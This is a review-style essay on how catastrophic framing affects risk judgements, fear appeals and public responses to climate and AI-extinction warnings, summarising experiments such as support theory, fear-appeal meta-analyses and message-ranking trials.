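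Ease of recall can even outweigh the amount of evidence. In a 1991 experiment, psychologists asked some people to remember six occasions when they had behaved assertively and others to remember twelve. The people who recalled six rated themselves as more assertive, although the others had twice as many examples. The second group seem to have taken the difficulty of thinking of twelve as a sign that they were not very assertive. The experiment tested judgements about character, so applying the result to disasters is a guess. If it holds, one memorable scenario could raise a reader's estimate of a risk's likelihood more than a long, laborious list. Nobody can remember a real case of human extinction or nuclear war between great powers, so the example that comes to mind most easily may be a film.

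Imagining an event may make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than the others did. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference, which suggests that imagining it was enough. In a second experiment, 93 students made predictions about a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record.

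More recent tests did not find that imagining a disaster makes people judge it more likely. In *A Terrible Future*, Bø and Wolff (2019) asked some of their 277 participants to imagine sitting in a restaurant abroad and hearing explosions and gunfire nearby. These participants rated the risk of terrorist attacks no higher than those who had thought about terrorism in general terms or had done no exercise. Terrorism may already be so vivid that imagining it adds little, so in *I Can See Clearly Now*, Bø and Wolff (2020) tested floods and extreme temperatures, which they expected to be less vivid. They again found no effect.

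Unlike Carroll's experiment, these studies measured perceived risk, which includes severity as well as probability. The 2019 study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5) but could easily have missed a small one. Still, they are closer to catastrophic framing than Carroll's experiment, which was about an election. In a pilot survey for the 2020 study, tourists who found a climate hazard easier to imagine also thought it more likely, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. The experiment is a reason to be cautious about treating this as cause and effect. People may find it easier to imagine what they already expect.

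### Spelling out the possibilities

A writer can also make an event seem more likely by spelling out what it includes, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) called unpacking in *Support Theory*. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Spelling out the alternatives to an event makes it seem less likely.

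Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found that doctors judged a set of possible diagnoses more likely when some of them were named, and judged another diagnosis less likely. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while those with the longer list gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the longer one.

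In a second test, 52 specialists in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged one of four prognoses:

| Prognosis | Average probability |
| --- | --- |
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether the patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, the two average probabilities added up to 99%, as support theory predicted. The inflation appears when people judge a specific possibility against several unnamed alternatives.

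Unpacking a general possibility into specific ones can also change decisions. In one study, medical students read about a patient with a fever and headache. When the text listed five possible diagnoses, 32% recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% when it mentioned only sinusitis, although the scan was equally valuable in both cases.

Other researchers have confirmed parts of this account and qualified others. A 2025 replication tested a related effect, in which the way a question divides up the possibilities influences the probabilities people assign. FORRT's replication database entry, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, records the result as mixed, with mostly successful tests but weaker effects. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues showed that, contrary to the theory, people's probabilities can add up to more or less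 than 100% even when there are only two possibilities.

A more surprising exception concerns numbers. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a bacterial infection from a flea bite. Participants then read one of three further explanations and rated how likely the infection was on an unnumbered slider, scored from 0 to 100.

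| Further explanation | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| One type of flea spreads the infection | 56 |
| Seven types of flea spread it, with no separate figures | 61 |
| Seven types of flea spread it, each with its own small probability, adding up to 58% | 48 |

Naming the causes raised the rated likelihood of infection, as support theory predicts, but giving each cause its own probability lowered it by more. The small numbers seem to have made people think of reasons why the infection might not happen. In another experiment, participants rated headaches from a medicine as less likely when they read about the main cause and a second cause with a probability of 0.001% than when they read about the main cause alone.

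In the example with ten routes, readers may put the total risk above 40% if a campaigner lists the routes without figures, and well below 40% if a careful analyst writes "5%" next to each. In these experiments, even stating the total clearly did not cancel the effect.

### Strong emotion and small probabilities

The mechanism critics of alarmism cite most often is probability neglect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this term in 2002 for people's tendency, when emotions are strong, to focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He was concerned that people would then demand expensive protection from frightening but very improbable dangers. Bø and Wolff give the example of airline passengers in an emergency, who will think about dying and not about how rarely planes crash.

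Sunstein relied partly on experiments in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). Given a hypothetical choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, most participants chose the money when both prizes were certain, but most chose the kiss when each had a 1% chance. Other participants said how much they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty or a possible painful electric shock. For the penalty, the median was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. The chance made much less difference for the shock, with medians of $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%.

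The kiss experiment has since failed to replicate in a large study. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated classic psychology experiments in many laboratories, found a very small difference in the opposite direction (d = −0.08), according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. The project did not repeat the electric-shock experiment, which is the closer parallel to a catastrophe, so that part of the claim remains open.

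The evidence that people ignore probabilities whenever a subject frightens them is too weak to justify leaving "about 5%" out of a warning that "nuclear war could kill more than 10 million people". If people did ignore probabilities in such cases, there would be little point in adding the figure.

### Stories about the victims of AI

One experiment tested short, vivid stories about four dangers of AI: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

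Every story raised concern, but the stories about individuals raised it significantly more. Participants also rated those stories as more vivid, and the researchers used a statistical analysis to attribute the difference in concern to this vividness. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers could randomly assign which story people read, but not how vivid they found it. The result fits earlier work on the "identifiable victim effect", in which people respond more strongly to one person in need than to a large number.

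The most compelling of the four stories was about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was hypothetical, while the other three came from news reports, so an invented future event moved people at least as much as real ones did. This is useful for people describing existential risks, which have no past victims, though none of the four stories was about extinction.

The experiment measured participants' concern but not how probable they thought a nerve-agent attack was, so it cannot show whether the stories brought their beliefs closer to the evidence. The stories may have improved the judgement of people who had never heard of the danger and worsened that of people who were already worried. The researchers took no position on whether more concern is a good thing, but they warned that vividness can go too far and suggested that the television series *Chernobyl* may have done so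 in its effect on opinions of nuclear power.

### What scenarios are good for

Tversky and Kahneman explained the appeal of detailed scenarios by pointing out that a forecast must be informative to be useful, although added detail makes it less likely to be right. A forecast that inflation will be between 3% and 12% is more likely to be right than one of 6% to 9%, but the narrower forecast may be more useful to someone setting a budget. A scenario with dates, causes and decisions takes this trade-off to an extreme. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set limits on its probability, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

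Detail also makes assumptions easier to examine. Unlike a bare statement that AI could escape human control, a month-by-month story such as the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has to specify what the machines can do, who is in charge and why nobody stops them. Critics can then pick out the step they find implausible, and the writers can say whether the rest of the story depends on it.

The study of doctors at Stanford gives planners the strongest argument for using scenarios. Doctors given the short list put too little weight on diagnoses that nobody had mentioned, and a longer list corrected this. Officials preparing for events without precedent are in the same position, but have no textbooks to consult. A scenario can remind them of a failure they have not considered, and working through several can reveal a weakness that would matter in all of them, such as a shortage of trained staff. Redelmeier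 and colleagues advised doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. Planners can apply this by describing the ways a crisis could end peacefully as fully as the ways it could end in war. They will overestimate the chance of disaster if they consider only disasters, and underestimate it if they consider only reassuring outcomes.

A scenario used to test a plan doesn't need a probability. A hospital that rehearses for a flood wants to know whether its generators will work, and the answer is the same whether such floods come every ten years or every thousand. Likewise, climate modellers use emissions scenarios to ask what would happen under each one.

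A scenario needs a probability when readers are likely to take it as a forecast, as they almost inevitably will if it has dates and stands alone. It also needs one when its author uses it to argue that one risk deserves money or laws ahead of others, because such decisions depend on the odds. The probabilities of the particular story and of the whole class of outcomes are then both relevant. After telling a story about a nuclear catastrophe on a winter night, a writer might add, "This exact sequence is very unlikely. Experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by any route at about 5% by 2045." If nobody has a defensible estimate for the class, the writer can say so and explain what the story is meant to illustrate.

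## What fear does to beliefs, support and behaviour

A vivid scenario can frighten people as well as change their estimate of the odds. Campaigners often use fear to prompt action, while critics warn that it makes people disengage. Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly on personal dangers such as smoking, tooth decay and HIV. On average, a frightening message moves people slightly towards what it recommends. There is less evidence on long-term, collective dangers, and it is less favourable to fear appeals.

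### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Early researchers thought of fear as a drive that pushes people to act. They expected a moderate dose to work best because too much would make people avoid the subject, but the data gave this idea little support. In 1970 the psychologist Howard Leventhal suggested that a frightening message sets off two processes, in which people try to control the danger and also try to control their own fear. Leventhal could not specify when one would win out over the other. The communication researcher Kim Witte offered an answer in 1992 with the extended parallel process model, which Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, describe as a sequence of judgements:

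1. The reader judges the threat: how severe it is, and how likely it is to happen to them personally (their "susceptibility"). If it seems trivial or improbable, they ignore the rest of the message.
2. If the threat seems serious and personal, the reader becomes afraid. The fear prompts them to judge efficacy: whether the recommended action works ("response efficacy") and whether they could carry it out ("self-efficacy").
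3. A reader who is confident on both counts thinks about how to reduce the danger, and usually follows the recommendation. A reader who doubts that the action works, or that they can manage it, tries to reduce the fear instead. They may deny that the danger applies to them, avoid thinking about it, or dismiss the message as an attempt to manipulate them.

In the model, the two parts of threat add together, as do the two parts of efficacy, and threat then multiplies efficacy. As a rough formula:

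motivation to act = (severity + susceptibility) × (response efficacy + self-efficacy)

Suppose people rate each of the four parts from 0 to 5. Raising the threat from 5 to 10 adds 50 points for someone whose efficacy is 10, but only 10 points for someone whose efficacy is 2. The second person is just as frightened, and much of the extra fear will lead to denial or avoidance.

A reader might answer the four questions very differently for a leaflet about tetanus and a warning about nuclear war:

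| Question | Tetanus leaflet | Nuclear warning with a petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How severe is it? | It can kill me | It could kill more than 10 million people |
| Could it happen to me? | Yes, through any dirty wound | Perhaps, some time before 2045 |
| Does the action work? | Yes, the vaccine prevents it | Nobody knows whether the petition will change anything |
| Can I do it? | Yes, at a clinic | Yes, in a minute |

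The model is ambiguous about the petition. Its formula implies that the ease of signing partly makes up for doubts about whether the petition will work, but its third step implies that those doubts alone are enough to make a frightened reader defensive.

### What the meta-analyses found

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Mike Allen, statistically combines the results of more than a hundred articles. The 2004 article is a French translation of it. Stronger fear appeals were associated with slightly more change in attitudes (r = 0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15), where a correlation (r) of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They were also associated with more defensive reactions (0.20), and people who reacted defensively tended to change less. A fear appeal can therefore be persuasive on average while making some of its audience defensive.

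Strong fear appeals produced the most behaviour change when efficacy was high and the most defensiveness when it was low, which fits the model. But the model also multiplies threat by efficacy, and this was its least supported part. The formal test found no significant interaction between the two, so each seemed to help regardless of the level of the other.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a larger analysis of 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. The average effect on a combined score for attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

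If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the fear appeal will score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time. If the message had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The table gives this percentage for different kinds of message.

| Fear appeals that... | Effect (d) | Chance that the person who saw the appeal scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
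| include an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 62% |
| include none | 0.21 | 56% |
| recommend a one-time action | 0.43 | 62% |
| recommend a repeated action | 0.21 | 56% |
| stress both severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 61% |
| stress severity alone | 0.23 | 56% |

The comparison at the bottom matters most for catastrophic framing, which is mainly about severity. In one of the breast cancer studies, the message that stressed susceptibility gave the odds for women in general and then added, "You also run that risk!" Messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was not statistically reliable. The difference between 0.39 and 0.23 is uncertain because the two confidence intervals overlap.

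Making a message more frightening may also stop adding to its effect beyond a moderate level. In the 21 samples that compared high with moderate levels of depicted fear, the two were about equally effective on average (d = −0.05), though the interval was wide (−0.34 to 0.24). If that holds for catastrophic risks, campaigners who have already conveyed that a danger is serious would gain nothing by saying it could end civilisation. However, a few newer experiments that tracked fear within the same person have found a curved relationship between fear and persuasion, which gives some support to the older idea that there is an optimal level of fear.

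The average of 0.29 probably overstates the effect of fear appeals in everyday use. About four in five samples measured the outcome on the same day as the message. The average participant was 23, and two-thirds were women, who respond somewhat more strongly. The team's estimate of that difference implies that an audience with equal numbers of men and women would show an effect about 0.05 smaller. The comparisons in the table are between studies, so messages that recommend a one-time action may differ from the others in ways that nobody measured.

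### The dispute over efficacy

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok were more sceptical in *Threatening communication* (2013). They accepted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy, in every combination, and measured actual behaviour. Six studies qualified. According to a later review by Bigsby and Albarracín, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), the team found no reliable effect of fear appeals on behaviour overall (d = 0.11), but an effect of 0.31 when efficacy was high. On this evidence, the effect of threat does depend on efficacy, as the multiplicative formula predicts.

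Peters and colleagues pooled only six studies, too few to settle much, but they had good reason to require measures of behaviour. Most of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled measured only attitudes or intentions, or combined them with behaviour, and people often fail to do what they intend. The two teams agree that fear appeals work better when people believe they can do something about the danger, but disagree about what happens when people don't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that appeals without an efficacy statement still work, but less well, while Peters and colleagues have argued that frightening people who feel helpless may have no effect or may backfire.

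Both could be right, because a message with no efficacy statement can still reach people with high efficacy. Allen and Witte point out that people who receive no information about efficacy rely on their experience and existing beliefs. Nearly everyone already knows that seat belts work and that people can stop smoking, so a frightening advertisement on either subject can leave this out. Readers of a message about nuclear war who rely on their existing beliefs may well conclude that nothing they do will matter.

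Bigsby and Albarracín separated assurances that the recommended action works from assurances that people can carry it out (self-efficacy). Across 158 comparisons of intentions or behaviour, involving 19,736 people, they found an average effect of 0.31. Appeals that assured people the action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that did not mention it. Assuring people that they could carry out the action made no difference (0.29 with the assurance, 0.31 without), but only one paper in the collection had varied self-efficacy by itself. The collection also overlaps heavily with that of Tannenbaum and colleagues, on whose team Albarracín worked, so the two averages are not independent evidence.

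In a smaller set of 19 comparisons, Bigsby and Albarracín found that adding efficacy information to an already frightening message had an effect of 0.79, far larger than the average effect of fear itself. Some of the comparison messages told people that the remedy did not work or was hard to use, which no real campaign would do, so 0.79 probably overstates the benefit. Still, explaining why the remedy works would probably help more than adding another frightening detail.

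### From personal dangers to collective ones

Four in five of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health. A tetanus vaccination protects the person who gets it, but someone who gives up flying bears the whole burden and barely changes the climate. For risks like climate change, the weak point is response efficacy (how well the recommended action works), which was the only factor that made a clear difference in their analysis.

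It is also harder to convince readers that a long-term risk threatens them. A reader in their sixties can answer a warning about 2100 with "That won't happen to me" and will usually be right, so the writer can only appeal to their concern for other people. Many of the actions campaigners ask for, such as eating less meat or driving less, must also be repeated for decades, and fear appeals have half as much effect on repeated actions as on one-time ones.

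Few studies have tested fear appeals about the environment or society, and they give little guidance. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 across 13 samples on these topics, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Bigsby and Albarracín's 2022 analysis found an effect of only 0.06 across 11 comparisons on the environment. With an effect that small, a person who saw the fear appeal would score higher than a person from the comparison group about 52% of the time. The 2022 estimate is probably lower partly because it left out attitudes, which are easier to change, but the two analyses also used some different studies and methods.

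Even for health, the evidence that fear appeals work is weaker for intentions and behaviour than for attitudes. A review of 54 articles, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found that fear appeals had larger effects on attitudes than on intentions to get vaccinated. The only study in the review that measured vaccination itself compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many people got the vaccine.

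Fear also doesn't determine what people do. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, whose argument appears in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, wrote that the onset of fear does not by itself predict whether people will sell their shares, check the weather forecast or run. A reader frightened by a climate scenario might vote differently, insulate the house, buy land further north or turn off the news.

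Fear appeals may work better for collective risks when the aim is a law or a treaty. Campaigners then need public support more than they need millions of people to change their habits, and fear appeals change attitudes more easily than behaviour. Voting for a party is closer to a one-time action than cycling to work every day, and a small shift in opinion can decide an election. Writers can also recommend collective action and give honest evidence that it works. For example, climate policy and cheaper renewables helped to make the RCP8.5 emissions scenario implausible. Whether fear shifts support for policy has to be judged from trials that measured it.

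### The 63-country trial

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 11 interventions suggested by experts, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The test measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share information about it, and performance on an effortful tree-planting task. The most effective intervention differed from outcome to outcome.

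| Outcome | What worked best | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Arousing negative emotion | 12.1% |
| Tree planting | Nothing | None |

Arousing negative emotion had by far the largest effect in the table, but that effect was on sharing, the outcome that required the least from participants. Several interventions reduced tree planting. Perhaps participants who had already worked through one exercise had less patience for another, or felt they had done their part. Since the same intervention can raise one outcome and lower another, a campaign that counts shares may learn very little about its other effects.

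The result for sharing may also help to explain why catastrophic messages are so common. If people are more willing to share a frightening post, it would reach a larger audience than a less frightening one, even if the less frightening one does more to increase policy support. Editors and campaigners who judge messages by audience size would then favour the frightening version.

The effects were small and largely limited to people who were not sceptical about climate change to begin with. A fear appeal that energises people who already agree may help an organisation recruit volunteers, but it does little to help build a majority.

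### Adding the word "crisis"

In a second international experiment, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues randomly assigned 10,527 people to read one of three messages (*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, 2024). One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another group read the same sentence and also that 88% of scientists agree climate change is a crisis. The control group read a message that mentioned neither figure. The table gives the effect of each climate message compared with the control message.

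| Outcome | 97% message (d) | 97% message plus "crisis" (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of the scientific consensus | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Belief that it is a crisis | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Adding the crisis sentence had none of the effects the team had hoped for, even on belief that climate change is a crisis. The only clear gain was that participants became more confident in their estimates of how many scientists agree.

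Većkalov and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that participants had less to learn from the crisis figure. On average, they had already guessed that about 84% of scientists consider climate change a crisis, close to the true figure of 88%, but they had put the consensus on human-caused climate change at about 85%, well below the true 97%. The second is that 88% sounds less impressive than 97% and may draw attention to the scientists who disagree.

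This was a mild test of catastrophic framing. Participants read that scientists see a crisis, but they did not read about flooded cities or failed harvests, and the message proposed no particular action. The volunteers were unusually well educated (68% had a degree) and mostly lived in cities. The trial is good evidence that the word "crisis" has little effect by itself, but weaker evidence about the effect of a film or a detailed scenario. The message substantially corrected people's estimate of the consensus but had almost no effect on how much public action they wanted.

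### Do dire messages backfire?

The best-known evidence that catastrophic messages can increase scepticism is Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). The paper argues that many people need to believe the world is fair, and that they may doubt the science to protect this belief when told that a climate catastrophe will strike innocent children. In the first experiment, 97 students read an article on global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical after the apocalyptic ending. In a second experiment with 45 people, those prompted to think of the world as just became more sceptical after a dire video and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

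Feinberg and Willer claimed that frightening messages reduce belief in climate change among people who believe strongly in a just world, though their study is often cited as proof of a general effect. The samples were also small for detecting an effect that depends on a second variable. In the first experiment, the two endings differed in content as well as mood, since only one mentioned solutions. The extended parallel process model would also predict defensiveness after the ending without solutions, regardless of any belief in a just world.

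Small experiments on fear can produce strong effects in either direction. Tannenbaum and colleagues include one on bulimia, in which some participants read that seeking help would be easy and others that it would be difficult. The fear appeal had a large positive effect when help was described as easy to seek (d = 1.40) and a considerable negative effect when it was described as difficult (d = −0.60), but each figure comes from only 22 people.

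Larger bodies of evidence offer little support for a general backfire effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested many kinds of message, audience and recommended action, and found none for which fear appeals did significant harm on average. Bigsby and Albarracín found a positive effect (0.23) even for the 17 comparisons in which the message cast doubt on the remedy. In the 27-country experiment, right-leaning participants and those with little trust in climate scientists, the people one would most expect to resist, corrected their estimates of the scientific consensus more than others did, though they had started further from the true figure. Results for sceptics were less encouraging in the 63-country trial, but mostly because the interventions did not influence them.

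Averages can hide a minority who react badly, and Witte and Allen's figures on defensive reactions suggest that one exists. The drop in tree planting also matters. Campaigners should probably worry more that a dire message will use up attention and effort without achieving anything than that it will turn believers into deniers.

### Climate anxiety and anger

Critics of catastrophic framing also worry about its effect on people who already take the danger seriously. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "climate anxiety" and use the term for anything from ordinary worry to distress that disrupts a person's life. One widely used questionnaire has eight items on how climate change affects thoughts and emotions, including brooding, and five on whether these feelings interfere with everyday life.

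Some anxiety about a real threat is sensible because it prepares people to deal with the threat. In the study that introduced the questionnaire, negative emotions about climate change were associated with taking action, but scores on the anxiety scale were not. In another study, anxiety that disrupts thinking and emotion directly encouraged environmentally friendly behaviour, but it was also associated with lower self-efficacy, which discouraged that behaviour. Some researchers use the term "eco-paralysis" for the extreme case, in which anxiety stops people from acting.

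von Gal, Fabiani and Piccardi (2024), in *Climate change anxiety, fear, and intention to act*, compared three texts in a small experiment with Italian volunteers, whose average age was 23. One group read about archaeology, another about the causes of climate change, and a third about its causes and future consequences. Afterwards, participants rated their fear, their anger and their willingness to take part in collective action, sign a petition and vote for a party that fights the climate crisis.

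The text on consequences aroused the most fear, especially in people with high climate anxiety. General anxiety did not predict fear. The same text produced the strongest intentions to act, although it contained no efficacy statement. The researchers had expected the text on causes, which aroused moderate fear, to produce stronger intentions. Among people who read the text on consequences, anger, but not fear, predicted the intention to act.

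Anger is a plausible motive for political action, which needs someone to blame or put pressure on. But the researchers did not assign people to be angry, so people who were already politically active may have become angrier. The analysis covered only 122 of the 265 volunteers, and only 33 of them had read about the consequences. The researchers excluded people who read implausibly fast and people with recent psychiatric disorders, so the results provide little evidence about the people whom a frightening message is most likely to harm. They measured only intentions, and did not check whether the angry participants went on to sign a petition.

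## How people respond to warnings of human extinction from AI

Much of the opposition to talk of human extinction from AI comes from people who also think AI is dangerous. They argue that such talk draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi call this claim the "distraction hypothesis". A *Nature* editorial in 2023 asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and some critics add that talk of extinction benefits the companies building AI.

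### A finite pool of worry

The psychological basis for the claim is the idea of a "finite pool of worry", which the psychologist Elke Weber helped to popularise. On this view, people can only worry so much, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Part of the evidence came from farmers on the Argentine Pampas, whose concern about political risks fell as their concern about the climate rose.

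The COVID-19 pandemic was a larger test of whether people have a finite pool of worry. If they do, fear of the virus should have displaced worry about climate change. Surveys of the same British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 found little sign of this. Other work on the pandemic suggests that attention is more limited than worry, because people discussed climate change less but did not become less worried about it.

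A person may be able to worry about extinction and biased software at once, but a committee has limited time, so discussing superintelligence leaves less of it for facial recognition. Warnings of extinction could therefore distract newspapers, parliaments and research funders from AI's present harms even if they do not distract individual readers.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, an online panel. All were American except 1,500 Britons in May. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in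 tone.

In February, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked about each separately, and in June they used all three measures. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

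| Rating | February | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made readers think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. In February they also made readers think it more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted readers from such harm. Perhaps one alarming story about a technology makes other complaints about it easier to believe, though the increase in perceived immediate harm in June was too small to be reliable.

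The drop of 0.42 in May is the only result that clearly supports the critics. Its P value was below 0.01 before the correction and 0.051 after it, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If all 69 were false, testing each at the 5% level would still produce three or four significant results on average.

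The drop in May missed the significance threshold by a thousandth, which is a poor reason to dismiss it. A better reason is that the June experiment, which had more participants, found a small rise in the same rating. A 95% confidence interval calculated from June's P value of 0.45 runs from roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which rules out a drop as large as the one in May. The experiments differed, though, because in May half the participants were British and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while in June all were American and rated every statement. The evidence is good enough to reject a large distraction effect, but the experiments could easily have missed a drop of a tenth of a point. The flat denial in the article's title goes slightly further than the evidence supports.

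Even a real drop in ratings would be hard to interpret. Someone who has just read about human extinction may rate the impact of biased hiring software 7 instead of 8 only because the top of the scale now means something worse to them. They might be as willing as before to support a law against such software.

Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. They probably do not consider job losses as bad as human extinction. A ten-point scale cannot show that one harm is thousands of times worse than another, so the average ratings are weak evidence of how people weigh a small chance of an enormous loss.

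Participants also saw only five headlines, in a single sitting. By 2024 the public had seen more than a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of slightly more of it. They could not show how years of coverage affect opinion. They also did not test whether attention to extinction takes news stories, grants and committee hearings away from present harms, which is the critics' strongest argument.

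### Choosing the most compelling message

Many campaigners have a different complaint, that warnings of extinction do not get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

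Researchers call this best-worst scaling. In its simplest form, the score of a message is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Jobs ranked first, children second, and weapons of mass destruction in the middle. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Its highest rank was fourth of six, among 18- to 24-year-olds.

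The method has an advantage over asking people to rate each message, because many people rate everything highly. But every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the eighteen messages' scores average about zero however good or bad the messages are. Coming last therefore means that Americans found the extinction messages less compelling than the alternatives, not that the messages failed to persuade anyone or put people off. The test had no control group, and it recorded what people chose on a screen, not whether they later signed a petition or wrote to a politician.

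Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the theme's average, which was zero without it. Better writing might have improved the extinction messages too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how a message presented it.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings of extinction do badly. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to things unconnected with their own lives. The test did not measure any of these. Avoidance of death is the least convincing, because two of their own examples are about death. One is the news about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, which drew strong public interest. They say online searches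 for "AI regulation" were near zero until those stories appeared in August 2025. The other is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, which they count as a successful campaign. Lack of connection with people's own lives fits these cases better, since parents can imagine losing a child, and many viewers in 1983 had lived through the bombing of cities. It would also explain why weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic theme but a familiar one, did better than extinction.

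Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations and say they want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. In a footnote, they say that people in AI safety, themselves included, were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and that such people seem to be unusual.

As that footnote suggests, an average can hide a strong effect on a small group. A message that strongly moves 2% of readers and bores the rest would come last in a best-worst test, but it could still recruit volunteers.

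### A trial that measured willingness to act

In 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, 11 in all, and measured their willingness to act. Its researchers describe the results in *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026). On an index from 0 to 100, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest.

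The top argument scored exactly 100, so the index probably expresses each argument's effect relative to the strongest. If so, extinction's score of 14 means that it did far worse than the environment, but doesn't measure how many people it persuaded. With about 300 people per argument, small differences in rank are also unreliable. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

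Anger predicted willingness to act better than fear or anxiety did, as in the small Italian experiment on climate change, and cause and effect are just as uncertain here.

Extinction came last in both message tests, but their other results had little in common. Jobs came first in the American test and were only moderately effective in the British one. The environment, which came first in Britain, was not among the six American themes. Such rankings depend on which themes are tested, and the top places may not last because anger and news change quickly. Extinction's last place is harder to attribute to chance or to the choice of competing themes, since the tests used different methods in different countries.

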